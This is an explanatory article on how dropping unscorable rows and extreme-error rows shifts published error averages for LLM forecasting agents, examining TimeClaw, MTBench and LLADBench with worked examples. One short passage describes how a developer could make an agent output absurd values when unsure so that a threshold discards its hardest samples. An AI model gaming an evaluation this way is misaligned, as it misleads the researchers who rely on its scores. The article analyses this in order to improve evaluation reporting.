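# How leaving out unscorable and extreme-error rows changes reported forecasting results

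## What happens between a forecasting agent's log and its published score?

A forecasting agent is a system built around a large language model that takes several steps to predict something nobody can look up yet. It may search a news archive, run a statistical model or write a short program before it answers. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 47 papers, counts a system as an agent only if the language model makes at least one decision that changes a multi-step workflow, such as picking a tool or revising a hypothesis, so a single prompt and reply does not qualify.

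Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of forecasting tasks, or samples. The researchers have the true answers, or will have them once the date passes, but the agent does not. They run the agent on every sample, record each attempt as a row in a log, calculate how far each forecast missed, and publish the average. That average may cover much less than the whole set, because rows can drop out at several points between the log and the published score.

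### Numbers and probabilities

In some benchmarks, the agent has to predict numbers. *TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent of the same name on 17 finance and weather tasks from MTBench, a benchmark that combines time series with text such as news (and is unrelated to MT-Bench, which tests chatbots). In several of these tasks, the agent must continue a series, such as a stock price over the next 7 or 30 days. The score measures how far the predictions are from the actual values.

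Others ask for the probability of an event. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gave 287 yes-or-no questions to agents that could read only material published before July 1, 2026. The agent answers each question with a number between 0 and 1. One question, which the statistics office settled on August 13, was whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes questions with several possible outcomes, where the agent has to divide its probability among all of them. It repeats each question at later dates as more news comes in.

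### One sample's path to the average

Take a simple weather sample: a week of temperatures from one station, with tomorrow's noon reading to predict.

The process starts with the scheduled count, N, which is the number of samples a system is meant to answer. Forecast-Dojo has 797 event-date pairs with four attempts at each, so N is 3,188 for every model in every setting.

The agent then runs, and the evaluation software writes a row to the log. Samples can already go missing at this step. *Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect, explains that if the whole process dies, say from a power failure, the log will lack any samples that the agent had finished but the software had not yet saved. A separate buffer on disk keeps those samples for three days, after which they are lost. Forecast-Dojo has small gaps of this kind. In one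 setting, 3,188 forecasts were scheduled, but GPT-5.6 Sol has 3,184 recorded forecasts and Nemotron 3 Super has 3,170. Somebody who had only the raw log, meaning all the recorded rows before any exclusion, would need the schedule to notice the gap.

A less drastic failure leaves a row with an error message and no forecast. By default, Inspect stops the evaluation at the first such error. Users can set it to tolerate some errors, for example in up to 10% of samples, and leave the failed samples unscored. They can also have it retry failed samples, but if a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts and so a better chance of success. UK AISI therefore recommends checking afterwards whether retried samples scored differently.

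When the weather run finishes, a small program called a parser looks for the forecast in the agent's text. It may find nothing usable because the agent refused, left out the number, or gave a range when the task called for a single value. Ye and colleagues call a forecast unusable if the parser rejects it or it contains no positive, finite probability. The rate of such failures varies widely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), unreadable forecasts made up at most 0.27% of the output on 965 questions. In Forecast-Dojo, 19.45% of the forecasts from gpt-oss-120b (about 620 of 3,188) were unusable when it had research tools but no memory.

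The scoring program also needs a valid true value. It may not have one if, for example, our weather station's thermometer failed at noon. Wang and colleagues drop questions if nobody can establish the outcome. A row with both a valid true value and a readable output is scorable, meaning the program can compute its error.

Even then, the row may not count, because some evaluations discard a row as an outlier if its error exceeds a set limit, called the error threshold. The average includes only the remaining rows, and the number of these rows is the effective sample count, n. Coverage is n divided by N.

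These letters are not standard, and Wang and colleagues' scoring formula uses N for the number of questions with a valid forecast, which is n above. When GPT-6 Sol could search only an offline archive, it gave valid forecasts for 264 of 287 questions, a coverage of 92%. With web search as well, it answered all 287. Most of the missing forecasts in Wang and colleagues' runs were for political questions that two OpenAI models declined to answer.

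### How the usual measures treat a very bad forecast

Four measures are the most common for number series. In their formulas, $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ is the forecast and n is the number of rows averaged. Suppose three true values are 100, 50 and 20, and their forecasts are 102, 47 and 25, so they miss by 2, 3 and 5.

- Mean absolute error (MAE): $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert \hat y_i - y_i \rvert$. Here (2 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3.33.
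- Mean squared error (MSE): $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$. Here (4 + 9 + 25) / 3 = 12.67.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE): $\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$. Here √12.67 = 3.56, back in the original units.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE): $\frac{100}{n}\sum_i \lvert \hat y_i - y_i \rvert / \lvert y_i \rvert$. Here (2% + 6% + 25%) / 3 = 11%.

MAE, RMSE, MSE and MAPE have no upper limit. If the third forecast had been 220 instead of 25, the MAE would be 68.3, the RMSE 115.5, the MSE about 13,338 and the MAPE 336%. That one row would supply 97.6% of the total absolute error and 99.97% of the total squared error. It dominates the squared measures more, but with a miss this large, all four are mostly determined by that row.

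MAPE has a further weakness because it divides by the true value. If the forecast is 2.1 °C and the true temperature is 0.1 °C, the forecast is off by two degrees, which is a 2,000% error. When the true temperature is exactly 0 °C, the percentage is undefined. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, most textbooks recommended MAPE anyway, but Makridakis, Wheelwright and Hyndman warned in 1998 against using it in some circumstances.

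Probability forecasts usually get a Brier score:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasts of 0.8 for something that happened and 0.3 and 0.6 for two things that did not give (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.163. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. For questions with several outcomes, Ye and colleagues add up the squared differences over all the outcomes, so their scale runs from 0 to 2, and equal probabilities on K outcomes score 1 − 1/K. A yes-or-no forecast gets twice the score on this scale that it gets on the other, which is worth checking before comparing figures from two papers.

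The Brier score has a ceiling, and this changes which exclusions matter. On 287 yes-or-no questions, turning one forecast from perfect into the worst possible moves the average by 1/287, or about 0.0035. No single row can wreck the result, so there is little temptation to cut off extreme errors, and the rows to worry about are the missing and unreadable ones. With MSE, a handful of wild rows can decide the published number by themselves. (How far a threshold can then move the average is a matter of arithmetic.)

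### An invented ledger

The following ledger is invented. It imagines one agent and 500 weather samples of the kind described above, each asking for a single temperature.

| Condition for staying in | Rows lost | Rows left | Share of 500 | Mean absolute error of the rows left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | – | 500 | 100% | not defined |
| Written to the log | 6 | 494 | 98.8% | not defined |
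| Run finished without a crash | 14 | 480 | 96.0% | not defined |
| Output readable | 20 | 460 | 92.0% | not defined |
| True value valid | 10 | 450 | 90.0% | 3.00 °C |
| Error no larger than 20 °C | 9 | 441 | 88.2% | 2.00 °C |

The nine rows in the last step are days of about 25 °C on which the agent answered in Fahrenheit. It wrote 77 and missed by 52 each time. Those nine errors add up to 468 °C, and the errors in the other 441 rows add up to 882 °C. A paper could therefore report the "mean error" as either 1,350 / 450 = 3.00 °C, which includes the nine rows, or 882 / 441 = 2.00 °C, which leaves them out.

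For the rows higher up, the phrase has no meaning until somebody decides how to score a missing forecast. The agent gave no usable forecast for 40 of the 490 samples with a valid temperature. If the researchers scored yesterday's temperature in place of each missing forecast, and it missed by 5 °C on average, the mean error would be (1,350 + 200) / 490 = 3.16 °C. A badly written script could also divide the sum of the 441 surviving errors by the scheduled 500, which gives 1.76 °C. This is the worst of the four figures, although it looks the most complete, because it treats all 59 lost rows as perfect forecasts.

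Scoring an unusable answer as zero can penalise or reward a system, depending on whether higher or lower scores are better. In *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), agents choose among listed answers, and higher scores are better. Refusals and invalid outputs get zero points and stay in the denominator, which penalises the system. If the score measured error instead, the same rule would reward the system, because zero is the best possible error.

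Evaluation software such as Inspect also needs a rule for samples it can't score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring, and one answer for which a second model, acting as grader, returned no readable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the crash had happened while the agent was still working, and the user had set Inspect to score unfinished work, the reported accuracy could have been 1/3.

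Two measures from the same run can also have different denominators. In the *WorldReasoner* (2026) benchmark, accuracy covers every question type, but the Brier score omits questions about quantities and time frames. In the invented ledger, if three of the 441 true temperatures were exactly 0 °C, the MAE would cover 441 rows and the MAPE 438.

### Whether the sample or the system caused the exclusion

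Of the 59 rows left out of the invented average, ten were lost because the thermometer had failed. It would have failed whichever agent was under test, so every system loses the same ten rows and comparisons between systems stay even. The 20 unreadable replies and the nine Fahrenheit answers were left out because of what this agent produced, which is called output-dependent exclusion. Another agent would keep some of those samples and lose others.

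An error threshold excludes rows based on the distance between the truth and one system's forecast, so which rows it removes depends on the system as well as on how hard the day was to forecast. On the same hard day, a system that forecasts well has its modest error counted in its score, while a system that fails badly has the row dropped and its error left out.

*AusClinBench* (2026) is a medical benchmark, not a forecasting one, but it gives an unusually clear account of its unscored results. Of 7,952 results, 38 have no score and are left out of the averages. Twenty-eight of these come from one faulty item on rheumatic fever, one for each of 28 systems. Six are replies that the parser could not read, four from Claude Fable 5 and two from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four are three timeouts and one rejected request on the model providers' side. The sample determines the exclusions caused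 by the faulty item, while the six unreadable replies clearly depend on the models' output.

Crashes and timeouts are harder to classify. A timeout can come from an overloaded server, which has nothing to do with forecasting skill, or from an agent that keeps repeating its searches, and the log may show the same error for both. Inspect's built-in scorers mark the tested model's reply as incorrect and keep it in the denominator when it does not match the required format, but drop the sample when the grader's reply is unreadable. This rule works when it is clear whose output failed. However, a grader may well fail more often on long or strange answers, in which case even this exclusion depends partly on the system being tested.

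There is also a kind of exclusion that depends on the system but not on its output. Ma and colleagues admit a question for a given model only if the model's stated knowledge cutoff comes no later than the date of the forecast, because otherwise the model might simply remember the answer. They log the reason for each such exclusion and do not count it as a failure. Two models can lose different questions this way, but anybody can work out which ones from the dates before either model has run. (In their main results the rule removed nothing: all 300 questions were admissible for all 27 configurations.)

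When exclusion depends on an agent's output, nobody can know in advance which rows will be excluded, and readers can't identify them afterwards from the published count. Suppose a second agent in the invented example also ends up with 441 rows. Both sets come from the 490 samples with a valid temperature, so the two averages might share as few as 392 samples even though the counts match.

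## What do the TimeClaw and MTBench papers say they leave out?

In an appendix to the TimeClaw paper, Liu and colleagues say that their averages omit rows they cannot score and, on the numeric tasks, rows with extreme errors, as in the last step of the invented ledger. They describe the extreme-error rule as official MTBench policy, but neither version of the MTBench paper contains such a rule. The TimeClaw paper does not state the error limit or how many rows exceeded it.

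### What MTBench asks for

*MTBench* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) pairs share prices with financial news from 2021 to 2023, and hourly temperatures at 50 US airports with reports of storms within 50 km. It tests whether a language model forecasts better when given the text as well as the numbers.

The names of the tasks are easy to misread. "7-day" and "30-day" refer to the history that the model sees, not to how far ahead it forecasts. In the 7-day stock task, the model gets a week of prices and predicts the next day. In the 30-day task, it gets a month and predicts the next week. TimeClaw keeps these names for its 17 tasks, and Liu and colleagues report 30 metrics on them:

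| Tasks | History | Required answer | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price, 7-day | 7 days, every 5 minutes | Prices for the next day | MAE, MAPE |
| Stock price, 30-day | 30 days, hourly | Prices for the next 7 days | MAE, MAPE |
| MACD, 7-day and 30-day | As for stock prices | MACD values for the same periods | MSE for each task |
| Temperature, 7-day | 168 hourly readings | Next 24 hours | MSE, MAE |
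| Temperature, 14-day | 336 hourly readings | Next 72 hours | MSE, MAE |
| Temperature indicators | 168 hourly readings | Next day's high, low and the difference | MSE and MAE for each value |
| Ten trend, correlation and multiple-choice tasks | A series, usually with text | One label or option | 14 accuracy figures |

MACD (moving average convergence divergence) is an indicator that traders use to spot changes in momentum. It is the difference between a 12-day and a 26-day average of the price, both weighted towards recent days.

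TimeClaw also leaves out some whole tasks. MTBench includes tasks on a second trading indicator, the upper Bollinger band, at both horizons, but neither is among TimeClaw's 17. TimeClaw omits OpenAI's o1 from its baselines as well, although o1's stock-price errors in the first version of MTBench are lower than TimeClaw's.

In the numeric forecasting tasks, each row holds a whole series. One stock example in the TimeClaw paper has 78 predicted prices, and a long temperature forecast has 72 values. A row's error is therefore an average over many values, and one wildly wrong value can greatly increase it. Suppose an agent forecasts 71 of 72 temperatures perfectly but writes 250 °C instead of 25.0 °C for the other. The row's MSE is then about 703, which looks like a total failure, but its MAE is only 3.1 °C, which looks ordinary. Whether this row exceeds an error threshold depends on whether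 the threshold applies to MSE or MAE.

### TimeClaw's exclusion rule, clause by clause

Liu and colleagues record some rows that they don't count towards the published summary. They exclude a row if it is "unscorable under the benchmark contract", meaning that it does not meet the benchmark's requirements for a valid question and answer. They list three grounds for excluding a row, introduced with "for example", so there may be others.

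The first is an invalid true value. This should be rare in MTBench, because Chen and colleagues clean the data before any model sees it. They discard stock samples in which prices are missing for more than 70% of the period, and they fill gaps in the temperature records by interpolation, that is, by estimating the missing readings from those around them. Both steps affect every system equally. (Filling the gaps does mean that some of the "true" temperatures are estimates.)

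Liu and colleagues also leave out predictions that the software cannot parse into the required type of output. For a temperature forecast, that type is a list of numbers. A list of the wrong length can still pass, because they adjust it to the right length with what they call MTBench's interpolation rule and then score it. They do not give a minimum length. A reply with 69 of the 72 values is presumably scored and one with no numbers is presumably left out, but it is unclear what happens to a reply with five.

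The remaining ground for exclusion is a run that "terminates abnormally". This could happen at many points in TimeClaw, because the language model runs behind an external service, the forecasting tools run on two local graphics cards, and the agent may call several tools before it answers. Liu and colleagues do not separate crashes the agent caused from other crashes.

TimeClaw uses failed attempts while the agent is learning but leaves them out of the test average. Before the evaluation, the agent practises on separate samples and tries at least two approaches to each. If no attempt produces a valid answer, the system records "failure evidence", which can shape its later advice on which tools to use.

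These three grounds can apply to any of the 17 tasks. The error threshold applies only to what Liu and colleagues call "cumulative numeric summaries". They do not define the phrase, but it most naturally covers the seven tasks with numeric answers, which supply 16 of the 30 metrics. On those tasks, they leave a row out of the average if its error is above a "task-specific official threshold".

The limit therefore differs between tasks, as it must, because temperature and MACD errors are on different scales. But the paper does not specify which error measure the limit applies to. Stock forecasts have both an MAE and an MAPE, and temperature forecasts have both an MSE and an MAE. The two averages cover the same rows if a single test removes a row from both, but they may cover different rows if each measure has its own limit. The temperature indicators complicate this further because each row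 contains three answers, and an agent could get the high right but the low badly wrong.

Liu and colleagues add that rows above the limit "may still be kept in the raw log for auditing". The few rows the paper prints from TimeClaw's test runs show that the software stores the error measures with each numeric forecast. One 72-hour temperature forecast, for example, has an MAE of 1.687, an RMSE of 2.323, an MAPE of 8.09% and an MSE of 5.398. Anybody with the full set of rows could therefore calculate the average with and without the threshold in minutes. However, Liu and colleagues don't commit to keeping every row, and the paper contains no link to the logs or to TimeClaw's code.

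TimeClaw says at the end of its appendix that the effective sample count can be smaller than the number of recorded rows. It attributes this to "the benchmark's official summary policy" and says it is not a reporting rule specific to TimeClaw.

### The missing counts

Liu and colleagues helpfully state the rule, which many readers would never have guessed existed, but the paper doesn't show how much it affected the results. It gives no threshold values, counts of dropped rows or effective sample counts for TimeClaw or any baseline. It also omits confidence intervals and significance tests, so Liu and colleagues advise caution about small differences. Readers could estimate some of the uncertainty from the accuracy figures, but they would need the number of samples behind each one.

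In TimeClaw, Liu and colleagues give only one sample count, 300 per task, which is for the practice phase. They do not report how many samples they scheduled for the test, and the number is not in the MTBench documents either. Chen and colleagues' MTBench paper and the benchmark's project page, Graph and Geometric Learning's *MTBench*, both describe two finance sets of 20,000 pairs each. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *MTBench*, lists 2,000 pairs each for the 7-day and 30-day stock tasks. The weather data has 2,000 pairs, 40 for each airport. Liu and colleagues may have tested on all of these pairs or on a sample.

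Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so a reported accuracy can sometimes rule out a particular number of questions. The dataset card lists 490 multiple-choice questions on finance for each horizon. TimeClaw's accuracy on the 7-day questions is 0.868, but 425 right answers out of 490 would give 0.867, and 426 would give 0.869. GPT-5.4's accuracy is 0.821, but 402 right answers would give 0.820, and 403 would give 0.822. Assuming one answer per question, neither figure can be an average over exactly those 490 questions.

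Dropped rows would explain this, but so would a slightly different set of questions. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because no whole number of correct answers out of 490 gives Gemini's 63.6% in Chen and colleagues' own results either. In another of TimeClaw's comparisons, on weather trends, the three accuracies are 0.423, 0.437 and 0.479. The smallest number of samples that could produce all three is 71, although many larger numbers could too. This method doesn't work for the average errors, which the threshold affects, because an average error can take almost any value whatever the number of rows.

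### Whether the threshold comes from MTBench

Chen and colleagues specify MAE and MAPE for stock prices, MSE and MAE for temperatures, and accuracy for labeled questions. Neither version of their paper mentions removing forecasts with large errors. The leaderboard on the project page has 56 columns of scores but no column for sample counts. Neither the project page nor the dataset card mentions a limit on error size.

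The second version of MTBench has an appendix on forecasts of the wrong length. Language models often return the wrong number of values when asked for a long list. When the task calls for 72 temperatures, for example, a model may return 69 or 78. Chen and colleagues cut long lists to the required length and interpolate short ones. Liu and colleagues correctly attribute this length rule to MTBench.

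The length rule keeps rows that a stricter benchmark would reject as unreadable, whereas an error threshold removes rows. The rule can also add to the errors of the rows it keeps. If interpolation stretches 69 values evenly over 72 hours, the first value stays in place, the value meant for hour 69 becomes the forecast for hour 72, and those in between move by up to three hours. This matters when temperatures are changing quickly. Cutting a list of 78 values to 72 is harmless if the extra six are at the end, but if the model repeated some hours in the middle, every value after them is assigned to the wrong hour. The repair could therefore push a decent forecast's error past the threshold in TimeClaw's evaluation and so exclude it.

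The limit may be in MTBench's public code rather than in the paper. Liu and colleagues' reference to an "MTBench-compatible evaluation path" suggests this, because the phrase sounds like it describes software. They also call the filter "official-style" in one place and the threshold "official" in another, which are not quite the same claim. Neither team states a value in any document, so the official thresholds remain unconfirmed.

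The published averages do show how low a limit could have been. In the first version of MTBench, DeepSeek has an average MSE of 101.28 on the 14-day temperature task when it is given the text as well as the series. An average cannot be higher than the largest number in it, so at least one row with an MSE that high must have stayed in. If Chen and colleagues had a limit on the MSE of a row in that task, it was no lower than 101.28, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 °C. Always answering with the average temperature in the dataset would give an MSE of about 69, judging by the standard deviation of 8.33 °C that they report, so their evaluation kept some forecasts that were worse than that.

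TimeClaw's results allow a similar calculation. GPT-5.4 has an average MSE of 5.336 on the 30-day MACD task, while every other system in the table is below 1.7. If Liu and colleagues filtered GPT-5.4's rows as they describe, and the filter used MSE, the limit for that task was at least 5.336. These lower bounds rule out a very strict limit, but they don't show how many of TimeClaw's own rows exceeded the actual limit.

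If the limit is part of MTBench's code, Chen and colleagues' published averages may also leave out extreme errors, and their paper does not mention it. In that case the two papers at least apply the same rule, though it would not remove the same rows from every system. If the limit is not in MTBench's code, Liu and colleagues introduced it, perhaps by using someone else's adaptation of the benchmark, and their averages do not follow the published MTBench method.

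### Differences between the two versions of MTBench

Chen and colleagues published MTBench in March 2025 and revised it in February 2026, three months before the TimeClaw paper. The results for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, changed a great deal in between. These are its MSEs for temperature:

| Task | March 2025 ("Llama3.1") | February 2026 ("Llama-3") |
|---|---|---|
| 7-day, with text | 48.54 | 20.47 |
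| 14-day, series only | blank | 37.74 |
| 14-day, with text | blank | 35.43 |

In the first version, Chen and colleagues explain that they left Llama's score blank in the long task because it did not produce lists of the expected length. This removes the system's entire result, but readers can easily see the omission, unlike a row missing from an average. Other models also returned lists of the wrong length, more often in the long tasks, but they have scores. The first version does not explain how Chen and colleagues dealt with those lists.

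The length rule in the second version could explain the filled blanks, since lists that were once unusable can now be scored. It is harder to see how the rule would cut the 7-day error by more than half, because Llama already had a score on that task. The model may also have changed. The first version used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while the second version's table of temperature indicators has separate rows for "Llama3.1" and "Llama-3", with very different values. Liu and colleagues give Llama-3 an MSE of 12.54 for the next day's high, while the first version of MTBench gives 33.87 for Llama 3.1 with text. That gap looks more like the result of a different model, or at least a different run, than of a correction to the same forecasts.

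Could the removal of bad rows explain the 7-day change? Suppose the forecasts stayed the same and Chen and colleagues dropped a share x of the rows, which brought the average MSE down from 48.54 to 20.47. The dropped rows must then have had an average MSE of 20.47 + 28.07/x. The MAE puts a second condition on the same rows. It was 5.26 in the first version, and Liu and colleagues, who also list an MSE of 20.47 for Llama-3, give an MAE of 3.54 beside it. By the same reasoning, the dropped rows had an average MAE of 3.54 + 1.72/x. For any group of forecasts, the MSE is at least as large as the square of the MAE, so

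$$\left(3.54 + \frac{1.72}{x}\right)^2 \le 20.47 + \frac{28.07}{x}$$

This holds only if x is at least about 0.17. Exclusion alone would have had to remove more than one row in six, with an average error of up to about 14 °C in those rows. That is possible if the model often produced the wrong number of values, but a few extreme forecasts could not account for the change. A new model, a new run, the length rule and some exclusion may each have contributed, and the two versions do not establish the cause.

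Some odd figures in MTBench are not evidence of missing rows. In the first version, GPT-4o's MAPE on the 7-day stock task rises from 0.685 without the news to 2.544 with it, while its MAE falls slightly, from 1.687 to 1.596. A typing error would explain this as well as anything else. The second version also gives two different weather MSEs for ChatTime, a model built to handle both text and time series.

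The second version hides some extreme results in another way, by reporting only ">100" in some cells for Moirai, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series. This is better than a blank cell because readers can see that the model did badly, but they can't tell an error of 101 from one of 10,000. An error of 101 could come from a model that is consistently poor, and an error of 10,000 from one that is usually fine but occasionally produces nonsense. An error threshold would matter most in the second case.

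## How far can an error threshold move an average?

The effect of an error threshold depends on how many rows it removes and how large their errors were. Call the threshold T, and let p be the share of scorable rows with an error above it. The full mean, which covers every scorable row, combines the mean that researchers report with the mean of the rows they dropped:

$$\text{full mean} = (1-p)\times\text{reported mean} + p\times\text{dropped mean}$$

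Subtracting the reported mean from both sides gives the gap between the two averages:

$$\text{full mean} - \text{reported mean} = p\times(\text{dropped mean} - \text{reported mean})$$

A threshold drops only rows with errors above T, so the dropped rows have a larger mean error than the rows that remain. Applying a threshold can therefore lower an average error but never raise it. In the invented weather ledger, p was 2%, the dropped rows missed by 52 °C, and the reported mean error was 2 °C. The gap between the full mean and the reported mean is 0.02 × (52 − 2) = 1 °C, so dropping one row in fifty cut the average error by a third, from 3 °C to 2 °C.

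The formula works for MAE, MSE and MAPE because each is a plain average over rows. For RMSE, readers have to square the reported figure, apply the formula to the squared errors and take the square root of the result.

### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems forecast the same 100 samples. System A misses by 2 every time. System B misses by 1 on 90 samples and by 50 on the other 10.

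| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, all rows | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Mean error with T = 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rows in the reported average | 100 | 90 |

B's average error is almost three times A's on the full set, but half A's with the threshold. The threshold doesn't change A's average, because A never misses by more than 2, so only B, the system with the failures, benefits. B's RMSE changes even more, falling from 15.8 to 1.0, while A's stays at 2.0.

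The ranking would still reverse if B had three failures instead of ten. With three misses of 50 and 97 misses of 1, B's full mean would be 2.47, still worse than A's, and its reported mean would again be 1.0.

There is also a sudden jump at the threshold itself. The next table changes only the size of B's ten bad errors.

| Error on each of B's ten bad rows | Full mean | Reported mean with T = 20 |
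|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 1.0 |

When the ten errors grow from 19 to 21, B's full mean rises from 2.8 to 3.0, but its reported mean falls from 2.8 to 1.0. Increasing those errors further doesn't change the reported mean.

A developer who knew the threshold could exploit this by having the agent answer 999,999 whenever it was unsure, so that the evaluation dropped its hardest samples. Something similar could happen unintentionally. Developers often try several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best score. If that score leaves out extreme errors, they may choose a version that occasionally makes extreme errors over one that occasionally makes moderate ones.

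### What readers can work out from p and T

Readers usually can't see the dropped errors, but they know that each one was larger than T. If the researchers publish p and T, anybody can calculate a minimum for the full mean:

$$\text{full mean} \ge (1-p)\times\text{reported mean} + p\times T$$

For B, this is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. A lost no rows, so its full mean is exactly 2.0. B therefore did worse than A, and a reader can work this out without seeing any of B's bad forecasts.

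The minimum doesn't always show whether A or B has the lower average error. If B had lost five rows in a hundred instead of ten, its minimum average would be 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, just below A's 2.0. B's average could then be slightly lower than A's, but only if its dropped errors averaged less than 21. With six lost rows, B's minimum is 2.14, so its average is certainly higher than A's.

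Two systems are much harder to compare when both have lost rows. Suppose the evaluation dropped one of A's rows, and A's other 99 errors are still 2. A's full mean is then at least 2.18, but it is 12 if the dropped error was 1,002. Knowing that B's full mean is at least 2.9 no longer shows which system is better. Liu and colleagues publish neither p nor T for TimeClaw, so readers can't calculate even the minimum.

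The full mean has no maximum when errors have no upper limit. Some measures do have a limit, such as the percentage error in *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025), which divides the miss by the sum of the forecast and the true value and so stays between 0 and 100%. If a benchmark used this measure and reported an average of 20% after dropping 2% of its rows, the full mean could be no higher than 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 21.6%. If it used MAE instead, the errors in the dropped rows could be any size.

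### One threshold for series of different sizes

Squaring the errors does not by itself change which rows a threshold removes. If each row holds a single value, a limit of 20 on the error removes the same rows as a limit of 400 on the squared error. The problem comes from applying one limit to series of very different sizes.

A limit of 100 on the squared error removes any forecast that misses by more than \$10. For a \$20 share, that is a miss of more than 50%, which should be rare over a few days. For a \$500 share, it is a miss of more than 2%. If a system misses both prices by 3%, its squared errors are 0.36 and 225, so the evaluation keeps the forecast for the \$20 share and drops an equally good one for the \$500 share.

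A limit of \$10 on the absolute error would do the same, but the problem is easier to see in dollars. Setting a separate limit for each task, as TimeClaw does, doesn't solve the problem if one task contains shares at many different prices. Units matter too, because a limit of 100 on the squared error allows a miss of 10 °C if the temperatures are in Celsius, but only 5.6 °C if they are in Fahrenheit.

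Percentage errors remove the effect of scale, but they become huge when the true value is close to zero. A 100% limit would therefore remove a forecast that misses by 2 °C on a 0.1 °C day but keep one that misses by 20 °C on a 25 °C day. The threshold mostly removes days with small true values, which aren't necessarily the days with bad forecasts.

An error threshold also treats high and low forecasts differently. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) point out in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that a forecast that is too low can't have a percentage error above 100%, while one that is too high can have an error of any size. (This assumes that neither the forecast nor the true value is negative.) If a share is worth \$100, a forecast of \$1 is off by 99% and a forecast of \$210 by 110%. A limit of 100% or more can therefore remove only forecasts that are too high. This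 helps systems that tend to guess too high, because it deletes their worst rows. Armstrong and Collopy also note that MAPE itself favours low forecasts. The threshold partly offsets that bias, by an amount that depends on the data and the systems.

### LLADBench's limit of 1,000

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatAD*, trained a family of language models to find anomalies in time series and built an evaluation called LLADBench. Part of it tests forecasting on 1,000 randomly chosen samples. The scoring software extracts the predicted numbers from each reply, cuts sequences to a uniform length and filters out forecasts with an MAE above a published limit of 1,000. The paper doesn't report how many forecasts the filter removed, either for ChatAD or for the models compared with it.

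Filtering out even two forecasts could easily change which model ranks first. The best version of ChatAD has an average MAE of 29.04, and the runner-up, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 31.56. The software could read 746 of ChatAD's 1,000 forecasts and 423 of Qwen's. The filter removes forecasts with errors above 1,000, so restoring one would raise ChatAD's average by at least 1.3 or Qwen's by at least 2.3. If the filter removed two forecasts from ChatAD and none from Qwen, ChatAD's average with those two restored would be at least 31.64, putting Qwen ahead. ChatAD's lead would be much larger than published if both removed forecasts were Qwen's. The filter may also have removed nothing, in which case the published averages are complete.

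A limit of 1,000 is too far above the typical error to make the average very stable either. ChatAD's 746 errors add up to about 21,700, so 22 forecasts just below the limit could account for the entire average. A forecast with an error of 990 adds about 1.3 to the average, but it would be left out if its error were 1,010.

LLADBench also uses the same limit for every series, whatever the scale of its values. Its instructions for extracting forecasts include one example with values around 19 and another with values around 1,600. If the true values are around 19, the filter removes a forecast only if it is more than 50 times too high, and it always keeps a forecast of zero. If they are around 1,600, the filter removes forecasts more than about 63% too high, as well as a forecast of zero.

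### The case for removing extreme errors

Forecasters have for decades made a serious case for doing something about extreme errors. One absurd value can swamp thousands of ordinary ones in an average. If 9,999 forecasts miss by 2 and one misses by a million, the average error is about 102.

Armstrong and Collopy cite a case from the M-competition, a large forecasting contest whose organisers published the results in 1982. Arnold Zellner had argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the contest because it had the lowest RMSE. When Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988, he found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

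Armstrong and Collopy tested how consistently each error measure ranks forecasting methods across different groups of series. They used each measure to rank 11 methods on five separate groups of 18 annual series, and ran a similar test with 13 methods on quarterly series. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between groups averaged 0.20 for RMSE and 0.70 for a much cruder measure, the percentage of series on which a method beats a forecast of no change. They calculated that, for annual forecasts one year ahead, it would take 170 series with RMSE to match the statistical significance that the cruder measure achieves with 18.

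Language models produce extreme errors too. Abbood and colleagues gave six models questions with numeric answers, such as dates and durations, and divided each error by a measure of how much the true answers vary. In one of their two datasets, the scaled errors of answers that were too high averaged 48.09, with a standard deviation of 334.80. With that much variation, it would take about 1,100 independent answers to estimate the average with a standard error of 10. The models' ranking also changed with the metric. Llama-3.1-8B came last of the six by share of exactly correct answers, but second by average scaled error.

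This evidence shows that a plain average can be a poor way to compare systems, but not that deleting the worst rows is the right remedy. Much of the problem in the M-competition was scale. RMSE keeps the original units, so a series with values in the millions can outweigh hundreds of smaller ones even if no forecast was absurd. Armstrong and Collopy therefore recommend relative errors for several purposes. A relative error is a method's error divided by the error of a no-change forecast for the same series. If the true value is 115, a forecast of 120 misses by 5 and a no-change forecast of 105 misses by 10, so the relative error is 0.5.

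Relative errors can themselves become extreme, because the no-change forecast is sometimes almost exactly right, which means dividing by a number close to zero. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler explain that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so collecting more rows doesn't stabilize their average. They propose dividing instead by the no-change forecast's average error over the series' past values. A single nearly perfect no-change forecast then has much less effect on the result, and no row has to be left out.

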